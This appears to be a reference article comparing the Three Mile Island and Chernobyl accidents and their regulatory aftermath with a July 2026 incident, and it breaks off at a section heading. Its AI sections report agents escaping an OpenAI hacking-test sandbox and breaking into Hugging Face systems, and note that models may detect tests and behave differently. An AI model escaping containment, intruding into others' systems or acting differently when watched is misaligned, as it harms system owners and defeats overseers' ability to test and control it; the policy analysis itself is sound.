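# Nuclear power accidents as a precedent for responding to autonomous AI failures

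## Reactor accidents, rogue AI agents and the comparison between them

A nuclear power accident is an event at a reactor that damages its fuel or releases radioactive material. Three accidents shaped the politics of civil nuclear power: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi on Japan's Pacific coast in 2011. Afterward, governments rewrote the rules for reactors and agreed to treaties on warning and assistance, and a few countries decided to give up nuclear power.

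In July 2026, an accident involving AI agents brought these three back into political argument. AI agents are AI models that carry out a task by taking many actions themselves. Without being told to, agents got out of a test at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People who write and campaign about AI have since cited nuclear power to forecast how governments will react and to argue for how AI companies should work.

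### How a reactor fails

In the core of a power reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. This chain reaction produces heat. Water flowing past the fuel carries the heat away, and the resulting steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly by dropping control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. This is called a scram.

A reactor keeps producing heat after a scram because splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments that go on decaying whatever the operators do. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at about 6 to 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and below 1 per cent within a day. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so its decay heat is some 200 megawatts at first and still 30 megawatts when it has fallen to 1 per cent. This heat has to be carried away continuously,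 and most plants do this with pumps that need electricity.

If water leaks out or boils off faster than the pumps replace it, the fuel heats up. The metal tubes around the fuel burst, releasing the radioactive material inside, and the uranium oxide pellets begin to melt. The *Glossary* of the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, defines a meltdown as the melting of fuel after the loss of coolant water. If enough fuel melts, it can melt through the steel vessel that holds the core. The vessel sits inside the containment, a gas-tight building. Whether the accident remains a ruinous loss for the plant's owner or becomes a disaster for the region depends largely on whether the containment holds.

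Two of the three accidents followed this course. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the staff, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. About half the core melted, but the containment stayed intact and held almost all the radioactive material, which the NRC notes was not the case at Chernobyl or Fukushima. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's operator, TEPCO, attributes that accident to a failure to cool the reactors. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the chain reaction itself surged during a test, and explosions tore the reactor open.

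Designers guard against all this with defence in depth, meaning several barriers and backups arranged so that no single failure can cause a release. Three Mile Island is an awkward example for both admirers and critics of the idea, because the valve, the instruments and the operators all failed within hours of one another but the last barrier still worked.

### The INES scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES, gives the public a single number for how serious an event was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civil nuclear energy, and the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, convened the experts who drew it up in 1990. The IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out seven levels above zero, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

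| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979; Windscale, United Kingdom, 1957 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
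| 1 | Anomaly | Breach of a plant's operating limits |
| 0 | No safety significance | |

Raters assess the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of defence in depth. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because of its wrecked core, although the NRC found no detectable health effects. An event that harms nobody and breaks nothing, but uses up the safety margins, can reach level 3 at most. The fire at Vandellòs was rated 3 as a "near accident". That is the scale's closest category to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

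Fukushima shows how provisional these ratings are. On 18 March 2011, Japanese authorities rated three of the damaged reactors at level 5 each. On 12 April they replaced those ratings with a single 7 after estimating the total release, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). They put that release at about 10 per cent of Chernobyl's. If each level strictly represented a tenfold increase, the two accidents would be one level apart, but both are rated 7 because that level has no upper limit. It covers every release equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine.

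INES has limits that matter for any comparison with AI. States use it voluntarily and rate their own events. According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, the scale does not replace emergency alerts and should not be used to compare safety between countries. The manual also excludes security events and malicious acts. That exclusion would make a break-in by AI agents hard to classify, because the victim would see a security breach and the company whose agents did it would see a failed safety barrier.

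### Regulators, licences and phase-outs

A regulator is a public body that decides whether an activity may go ahead, inspects it, and can punish those who break its rules. Under licensing, the activity may start or continue only with the regulator's permission, called a licence. In the United States, a company that wants to run a reactor must first show that the plant could withstand a set of hypothetical accidents without releasing more radiation than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows.

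The regulator then continues to oversee each plant. At least two NRC inspectors live near each American plant and work only there, and operators must report significant events to the NRC immediately. Even a wrecked reactor keeps its licence. In 2020 a company named TMI-2 Solutions acquired the licence for the damaged unit at Three Mile Island, along with responsibility for the remaining dismantling work. Regulators can also make plants that already hold licences meet new safety rules, which is called backfitting, so an accident at one plant can become expensive for the owners of all the others.

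A phase-out is a larger, political decision. A government or parliament resolves to close all the country's existing reactors by a set date, including those with spotless records, and to build no new ones.

AI developers in the United States need no such permission. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that invited them to submit new models for government testing before release but expressly ruled out any mandatory licence (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, *Fortune*, 2026).

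### AI agents, weights and sandboxes

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is made by training, a long automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at predicting text and carrying out tasks. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers anywhere. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

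A chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent is the same sort of model connected to tools, so it can run a program, read the result, try something else and carry on for hours. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's error, such as deleting a database or logging in with somebody else's password, may be complete before anyone looks.

Before releasing a model, developers test how much it could help a computer criminal. In a typical test of hacking skill, they give an agent a target computer with weaknesses and a goal, such as fetching a hidden piece of text, and count how often it succeeds. They often disable the model's refusals, because they cannot measure its ability if it refuses. The tests run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems.

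A sandbox does for the test roughly what a containment building does for a reactor. Heat and gravity determine where molten fuel goes, so an engineer can calculate how thick the concrete has to be. But an agent in a hacking test is tasked with finding ways past barriers, and the sandbox is one more barrier. Reactor engineers have never had to build a containment for something that could search it for gaps. Sridhar Iyer of the network security company Versa told Kahn and Forlini that security controls must stay outside the model and work regardless of the instructions it has received, and few reactor engineers would disagree.

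A rogue-agent incident is an event in which AI agents take harmful actions that neither their developer nor their user intended or authorised. The break-in at Hugging Face qualifies, but a bank robbery carried out by an agent on a thief's instructions does not, because the thief intended it. Such incidents can have different causes. One possible cause is misalignment, in which a model chooses aims or actions that the people in charge of it do not want. Others are careless instructions and a badly built sandbox. Loss of control is a more serious situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. An incident can end within hours, with every agent switched off, without reaching that point.

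### Who draws the comparison

On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Kahn and Forlini wrote that some AI security experts had thought for years that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". They did not name these experts. The forecast is that officials will disregard researchers' warnings until an accident frightens the public, and will then make rules.

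The named experts were more careful about whether that moment had come. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the break-in a wake-up call about loss of control. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it a warning shot, which implies that worse is still to come. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that it would bring regulation by itself. He saw it as one of several shocks, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring with its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Wallich also noted that most existing AI regulation does not cover what developers do with models inside their own companies, and the July test was internal use of this kind. A nuclear regulator would have a similar gap in its powers if it had authority over the electricity a plant produces but not over the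 plant itself.

In an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, David Robinson explained why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports on 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that this method fails as AI grows more capable. He wanted AI companies to work as nuclear plants and the aviation industry do, with layers of safeguards and slow planning, so that ordinary human error, which he considered inevitable, could not lead to catastrophe.

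Some coverage, such as *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026), presented the essay as a call for regulation. Robinson's complaint was mainly about culture and much less about a missing rule, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

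History partly supports Robinson's argument. Nuclear plants rely on redundancy and slow planning, but the industry learned much of this from its own failures. The NRC credits Three Mile Island with sweeping changes in operator training, emergency planning and the design of controls. American reactors already had backup cooling in 1979, but the operators at Three Mile Island reduced its flow. Robinson also described a problem for which nuclear engineering has no remedy. As Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* summarises the essay, models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and may behave differently afterwards.

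### What to look for, and how far three accidents can be trusted

The quality of the "Three Mile Island for AI" forecast depends on how governments responded to the real accidents. Their responses were of three kinds. Domestic rules are changes to a state's own licensing, inspection and reporting. International agreements are commitments between states, above all to early notification, the duty to warn other states promptly of an accident that may affect them. National exit is a decision to give up the technology, which for nuclear power means a phase-out. For AI, the equivalents would include compulsory safety tests, a duty to tell other governments about an escaped agent, and a national ban on building or using certain systems.

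Three accidents are a very small sample. The IAEA's public leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* advises against comparing countries by their INES ratings, partly because events at level 2 and above are so few. The same problem is worse for a rule about governments drawn from three cases. The accidents happened under three different political systems over 32 years, and they were not independent, since governments in 2011 already had the treaties of 1986.

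The choice of cases also biases the sample. Kyshtym ranks above Three Mile Island on the scale and Windscale ranks level with it, but neither 1957 accident comes up much in arguments about AI. People remember Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima partly because so much followed from them, so a study of these three will tend to overstate how reliably an accident produces new rules.

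## Three Mile Island, 1979: the licensing overhaul in the United States

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, on an island in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, melted on 28 March 1979, 13 months after receiving its operating licence. The NRC had granted the licence with several safety questions still open. Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed 12 people to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, took more than 150 formal depositions and delivered its report on 30 October.

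### The stuck valve

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water the steam generators could not draw heat from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure in the reactor's own cooling system rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady, opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

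A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators assumed it had closed, and for more than two hours they did not realise that the reactor's cooling water was escaping through it.

Emergency pumps started automatically and drove about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the system. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank they had learned never to let fill completely, and they had no gauge for the water around the core. They cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute and later switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water dropped below the top of the fuel and the core overheated. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

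The control room made the problem hard to diagnose. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. Some important gauges were on the back of the control panel.

The metal tubes around the fuel contained zirconium, which reacts with very hot steam to produce hydrogen. Some of the hydrogen burned or exploded inside the containment building and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch, but the building held. In October 1979 nobody knew how bad the damage was. One NRC study estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel had become liquid. Workers lifted the head off the reactor vessel in July 1984 and removed the last fuel in January 1990. By then it was clear that about half the core had melted.

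Very little radioactive iodine, the main worry for public health, reached the outside air. The Commission put the release at 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity), while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of other radioactive gases also escaped. The Commission estimated that the largest dose to anyone off the site was 70 millirems. People in the area receive 100 to 125 millirems a year from natural sources, according to the NRC.

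The Commission estimated that the accident would cause few cancer deaths, if any. One projection put the expected number at 0.7 among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles. Using the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare, independent events, the Commission calculated about a 50 per cent chance of no deaths, 35 per cent of one and 12 per cent of two. Some 325,000 of the same people would eventually die of cancer from other causes, so no statistical study could detect any additional deaths.

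The Commission found that the most serious health effect was mental stress, which was severe but short-lived. Official confusion caused some of it. On Friday 30 March, staff deliberately vented gas from a tank through a line they knew leaked. NRC officials misread the resulting burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation. Governor Dick Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, other NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel was about to explode.

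### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same sequence had begun 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. They were luckier than the operators at Three Mile Island because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes they closed the block valve behind the stuck one.

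Several people recognised the danger in the Davis-Besse event, in which operators had interrupted the emergency cooling. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memorandum 13 months before Three Mile Island that the same mistake at full power would probably uncover the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the misleading pressurizer level and sent the analysis to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. None of this led to a warning to other plants. The NRC did publish a description of the event, but filed it under valve malfunctions and left out the operators' mistake.

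One NRC inspector pursued the matter inside the agency for five months without result, then took it directly to two of the commissioners. They met a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the commissioners thought it deserved a closer look.

The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure". Staff raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody was responsible for bringing them to a decision and telling the operators. Plant owners and suppliers also had a financial incentive not to report problems that might lead to stricter rules, especially when it was unclear which of them would have to pay.

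The accident should not have surprised the NRC's analysts. A 1974 federal study of reactor risk had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks designers planned for, and could do the same damage. The Commission took that study to mean that an accident of this kind was to be expected by then, because American reactors had already run for more than 400 reactor-years in total.

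### What the Kemeny Commission found

Investigators for the NRC's inspection office concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures. The Kemeny Commission accepted that the operators' actions were the main cause of the damage, but did not think this explained much. The procedures were confusing, the training had not covered an accident like this, and the simulator the operators had practised on could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell.

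The Commission traced much of this to licensing. To get a licence, a company had to analyse accidents in which one thing failed, but not accidents in which two systems failed independently. The NRC also divided equipment into "safety-related" items, which it reviewed strictly, and everything else, which it mostly did not review. Neither the relief valve at Three Mile Island nor the block valve behind it was classed as safety-related, in each case because the other valve was there.

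The NRC labelled problems common to many plants "generic" and could license a plant before anyone had solved them. It also seldom reviewed whether plants that already had licences should meet new rules. The Kemeny Commission found that an old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC, even though Congress had split it off from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion. One sitting NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still trying to nurture a growing industry.

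The Commission thought the existing rules were so long and complicated that companies had come to treat compliance as if it were safety, so it did not see more rules as the answer. It most wanted a change of attitude. Witnesses repeatedly described a "mindset" in which engineers put enormous effort into equipment and assumed that operators could only improve matters. A government cannot order people to change their attitudes, but it can replace managers and reorganise offices, and the Commission's main proposal was of that kind.

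The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners who ran the NRC with a single administrator, whom the president would choose from outside the agency, with Senate confirmation, and could dismiss. A separate committee of up to 15 people would oversee the new agency and report to the president and Congress every year. The Kemeny Commission argued that five equal commissioners could neither manage a large staff nor run an emergency, and that the commissioners were unclear about their own roles.

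The Commission took no position on whether the country should continue with nuclear power and did not ask for a general halt to licensing. It asked the NRC to consider the new safety measures, the owner's competence and the local emergency plans before each new permit or licence. The consumer advocate Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, accused the Commission of avoiding clear answers, and noted that members of both parties in Congress had praised the report and that the nuclear industry was relieved.

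### Carter keeps the commissioners

On 7 December 1979, Carter said that he agreed fully with the letter and spirit of the recommendations (Carter, 1979, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions*). But he did not adopt the most prominent one, instead keeping the five commissioners and giving the chairman more power. He promised to appoint a new chairman from outside the NRC and told the agency to speed up the posting of resident inspectors. He also gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) charge of emergency planning beyond the plant fence.

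Carter sent Congress the reorganisation plan in March 1980. The plan, as reproduced in the U.S. Code (1980), made the chairman the chief executive of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and let him act alone in an emergency, reporting to the other commissioners afterwards. Until then, the law had barred the commissioners from delegating their emergency powers to any one member. The five commissioners kept their votes on policy, new rules, individual licensing cases and the appointment of senior officials. Carter later amended the plan to give them a say over four more senior posts.

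This change was much smaller than Kemeny's group had wanted. It addressed the confusion of the five days in March but left the agency's political structure unchanged. Carter defended it by arguing that several people should deliberate together on rules and cases. A single administrator whom the president could dismiss would also have brought nuclear safety under closer White House control, which may seem good or bad depending on who is president.

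Presidents have since found other ways to influence the NRC. The agency is now rewriting many of its rules under an executive order from President Trump, and the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* counts more than 20 draft rules so far. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a report by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues on five decades of attempts to reform the agency, finds gains in efficiency but warns that badly targeted changes could damage public confidence.

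### The licensing pause

After the accident the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences and construction permits while it worked out what had to change. Carter supported the pause but wanted it to end within six months of his December speech, because Iran's revolution had disrupted oil supplies. By his figures, one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels of oil a day.

The licensing pause was short. According to the NRC's history, it ended in February 1980 for fuel loading and low-power testing. In August 1980, 17 months after the accident, the agency issued the first new full-power licence, to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 others. In 1985 it allowed the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island to restart.

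So the United States neither gave up nuclear power nor suspended it for long. Its response was also domestic. The accident led to no treaty on warning other countries, and governments agreed on one only in 1986. Some of the strongest political reactions were abroad, including in Sweden, which held a referendum on the future of nuclear power in 1980.

### The action plan

The NRC began giving orders months before the Kemeny report appeared. Between 1 April and 26 July 1979, its inspection office sent operating plants nine bulletins that asked them, among other things, to study the chronology of the accident. The agency reversed some of its early advice. In April it told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running when emergency injection started, and in July it told them to turn the pumps off.

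In May 1980 the NRC gathered the work into one action plan, NUREG-0660. The agency's *Section 1 TMI Action Plan Items* describes four chapters of tasks for NRC staff and the plants, and a fifth on the agency's own policy and management. That November the NRC published *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements* (1980), or NUREG-0737, which spelled out what plant owners had to do.

Many of the requirements addressed a particular failure. Plants had to install instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves, and equipment that warned operators when cooling water was close to boiling. Owners had to review their control rooms and put the most important readings together on one display. Every shift also needed a technical adviser with engineering training, who could step back from the alarms and think about what the reactor was doing. The agency tightened operators' training and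 examinations and pushed companies to use simulators more.

Some of these measures predated the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had considered requiring better instruments for use in accidents as early as 1975, but had delayed after the industry objected. Resident inspectors dated from 1977. The accident made it much harder to oppose measures that officials had already worked out. This may be why many of them went through quickly, while the new idea of a single administrator did not.

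The NRC also set up an office to look for patterns in fault reports from operating plants, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse. In the same years it began requiring plants to report significant events immediately, and it opened an operations centre to take the calls around the clock.

### Ten miles

The evacuation rule caused the most trouble. Before the accident, plants had to plan only for a "low population zone" around the reactor, which at Three Mile Island had a radius of two miles. None of the communities within five miles had an emergency plan. During the accident, the NRC considered evacuating people as far away as 20 miles.

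Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman at the time of the accident, had told Congress that the agency did not impose stricter emergency planning on existing plants because it had to weigh the cost. A congressional committee found that the cost was not significant. The new emergency planning rule covered existing plants as well as those under construction, a clear case of backfitting. Every owner needed a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of the plant, and the NRC and FEMA would test and evaluate these plans.

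But the plans needed help from local police and officials, and the NRC could not make state governments cooperate. Governors who opposed a plant could now refuse to take part. New York did this at Shoreham on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island, and the owner eventually agreed never to operate the finished plant. Massachusetts did the same at Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire. The NRC responded in 1988 with a "realism rule", which assumed that state officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand. Seabrook got its licence in 1990, 17 years after its owners applied to build it.

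The agency intended the rule to protect people near the plants, but until 1988 it effectively gave state governments something close to a veto. Probably few of the officials who drafted it expected this.

### The industry inspects itself

Reactor owners had begun to organise before the Kemeny Commission reported. In 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. The commission suggested that INPO might set and police the industry's own standards of management and operation, since meeting government rules did not guarantee safety.

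Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and people on loan from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews work and comparing what they see with the best practice elsewhere. It then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but its leaders tell them to the companies' chief executives, in front of one another, at an annual meeting. The companies' jointly owned insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

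INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of the institute, explains why companies listen to it anyway. After Three Mile Island, the owners of well-run plants understood that a serious accident at a badly run one could turn the public and the regulators against all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. Most also sold electricity in protected territories at the time, where they faced little competition and lost nothing by sharing what they knew.

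Rees's own evidence also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO complained for years about poor management at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but changed little. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO pressed the company's directors much harder, and the top executives left.

Critics object mainly to the secrecy of INPO's reports. Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear group that Nader had founded, sued to obtain reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could withhold them. The industry argued that plants would be less candid if outsiders could read the results. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents people living near a plant from finding out how its peers rate it.

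American plants improved after 1979, but INPO's contribution is hard to separate from that of the NRC's action plan, because both began at the same plants in the same years. Neither prevented years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve failure in 1977 had foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

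### Did the accident stop reactor building?

The American market for new reactors collapsed several years before the Three Mile Island accident, although people often blame the accident for the decades after 1978 in which no American company ordered one. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 38 orders in 1972, 42 in 1973 and 28 in 1974. In 1975 and 1976 together, companies cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that companies had postponed 70 reactors on order by the end of September 1974.

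The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations came before 1979, and that every reactor ordered after 1973 was eventually cancelled. They count slower growth in demand among the most important causes. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year in the 1960s, and companies had ordered plants expecting this to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, growth fell to around 3 per cent. Companies aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 per cent more.

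Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that borrows billions and earns nothing for ten years. Companies had also begun building many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, so investors could no longer count on customers to cover a plant's cost overruns.

Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, repeated the argument after Fukushima to caution against explaining the fortunes of nuclear power by its accidents. The argument is convincing about reactor orders, since an accident in 1979 cannot have caused a collapse that began in 1974.

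*Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the Washington think tank AEI, compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones. For American reactors under construction at the time of the accident, building times rose to between 13 and 17 years and costs to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. French costs rose much less. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip examined 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* and also found that the rapid cost increase in the United States after Three Mile Island was unusual.

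These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, so high interest rates do not directly explain them. Slow demand may explain some of the delay, because a company with too much capacity is in no hurry to finish a plant, and a slow project costs more. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants under construction, but add that costs were already rising quickly before 1979. Most likely, the accident made reactors already under construction considerably more expensive but did little to stop new orders, because companies were placing hardly any by then.

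Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go much further, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. They calculate that the country could have avoided about 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million early deaths by replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power. They start from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by the year 2000, which companies had in practice abandoned by the mid-1970s. The fleet also kept growing after the accident, from 72 operating reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as companies finished plants they had ordered long before.

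The accident could still have prevented a recovery in reactor orders. Companies might have started ordering again in the 1980s if they had had the public's trust and stable rules. This can't be tested, but a large recovery seems unlikely because demand was so weak.

### Public opinion, and the idea of a warning shot

In a 1994 article, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected three decades of American polls on nuclear power. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45 per cent. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again, partly because the Kemeny report put the accident back in the news. According to the NRC's history, one survey found more opponents than supporters of new plants for the first time. However, most people did not want to close existing plants,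 and government policy ended up close to that position.

Some advocates of AI regulation have studied this episode as a model of a warning shot, an accident that does visible but limited harm and moves governments to act. Polls partly support this view. Opinion shifted by about 15 points after an accident that killed nobody, and the shift did not depend on the public understanding reactors. In one newspaper poll, more than a third of respondents expected a mushroom cloud.

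Three Mile Island attracted far more attention than earlier reactor accidents in the United States, some of which had been fatal. One reason was that *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before, and journalists kept comparing the two. It was also a slow week for other news, and television networks gave the accident about 40 per cent of their evening coverage. The company's spokesmen made things worse by giving reassurances that they then had to withdraw.

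The advocates conclude that they should build alliances, influence news coverage and fiction, and prepare detailed proposals before an AI accident happens. The advice about proposals has the best support in the record, since the NRC moved fastest on measures that its staff had already considered. The advocates also suggest persuading AI developers to regulate themselves, because reactor owners did so through INPO and knew more about the technology than legislators did. That inference is weaker, since INPO got its way at Peach Bottom only after a regulator had used its power to shut the plant.

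The paper acknowledges limits to the comparison, which rests on one accident in one country. It also notes that most people can picture a meltdown more easily than an AI system with harmful aims, that American politics is more partisan than it was in 1979, and that AI companies may have much more political influence than the reactor owners had.

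## Chernobyl, 1986: an accident first detected abroad

Three Mile Island released so little radiation that other countries needed no warning. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, a Soviet plant about 130 kilometres north of Kyiv, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. The Soviet government did not alert the countries downwind. Sweden detected the radiation two days later, when workers at one of its nuclear plants set off an alarm.

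### A reactor that gained power as its water boiled

Chernobyl's four reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. The core was a huge block of graphite with about 1,700 vertical channels, which held the uranium fuel and the water that cooled it. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite slowed them and the water mostly absorbed neutrons, so when the water turned to steam, the reactor could gain power and make more steam.

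Engineers call the strength of this effect the void coefficient, after the steam bubbles, or voids. It depended on the age of the fuel. Reactivity is the tendency of a chain reaction to grow. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), losing all the water would have lowered the reactivity of a fresh RBMK core by 2β, but raised that of a core in long use by 4β to 5β. β is the fraction of neutrons, under 1 per cent, that emerge some time after an atom splits. These late neutrons keep the reaction slow enough to control. If reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply many times within a second.

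The control rods also had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below each absorbing rod, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so the first moments of a scram could increase the power at the bottom of the core. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully.

Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The computer that calculated this figure took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. The operators thought the rule was meant to help them spread the power evenly. They did not know that the void coefficient became more dangerous as they withdrew rods.

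### The test

The accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need time to start, and engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could drive the cooling pumps while it spun to a stop. On 25 April the operators began reducing the power of Unit 4. They ran it at half power for about 11 hours with the emergency cooling switched off. Shortly after midnight the power dropped to 30 megawatts, about 1 per cent of the normal level.

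At such low power the core fills with xenon, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons. The operators could raise the power again only by pulling out nearly all the rods. They reached 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test, although its programme called for at least 700. By then the equivalent of six to eight rods remained in the core.

At 1:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it was powering slowed down, so less water reached the core and more of it boiled. The command for an emergency shutdown came 36 seconds later, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels, but many more burst. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate on top of the reactor, breaking the remaining channels.

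The RBMK had strong compartments around its cooling pipes but no containment building over the reactor, so the explosion opened the core to the air. Experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that Soviet industry had found containment buildings and large steel vessels hard to make, and that the RBMK had let the industry expand nuclear power without them (*Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*). The Soviets estimated that about 50 million curies, plus or minus 50 percent, escaped over 11 days. About a quarter of this escaped on the first day. The daily release fell until 1 May, then rose fourfold by 5 May before it almost stopped.

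Thirty-one people died within months. Estimates of later deaths vary widely. A 2005 United Nations study projected about 4,000 deaths among clean-up workers and evacuees, while Greenpeace estimated 200,000 deaths from 1990 to 2004 alone.

### Sixty-eight hours

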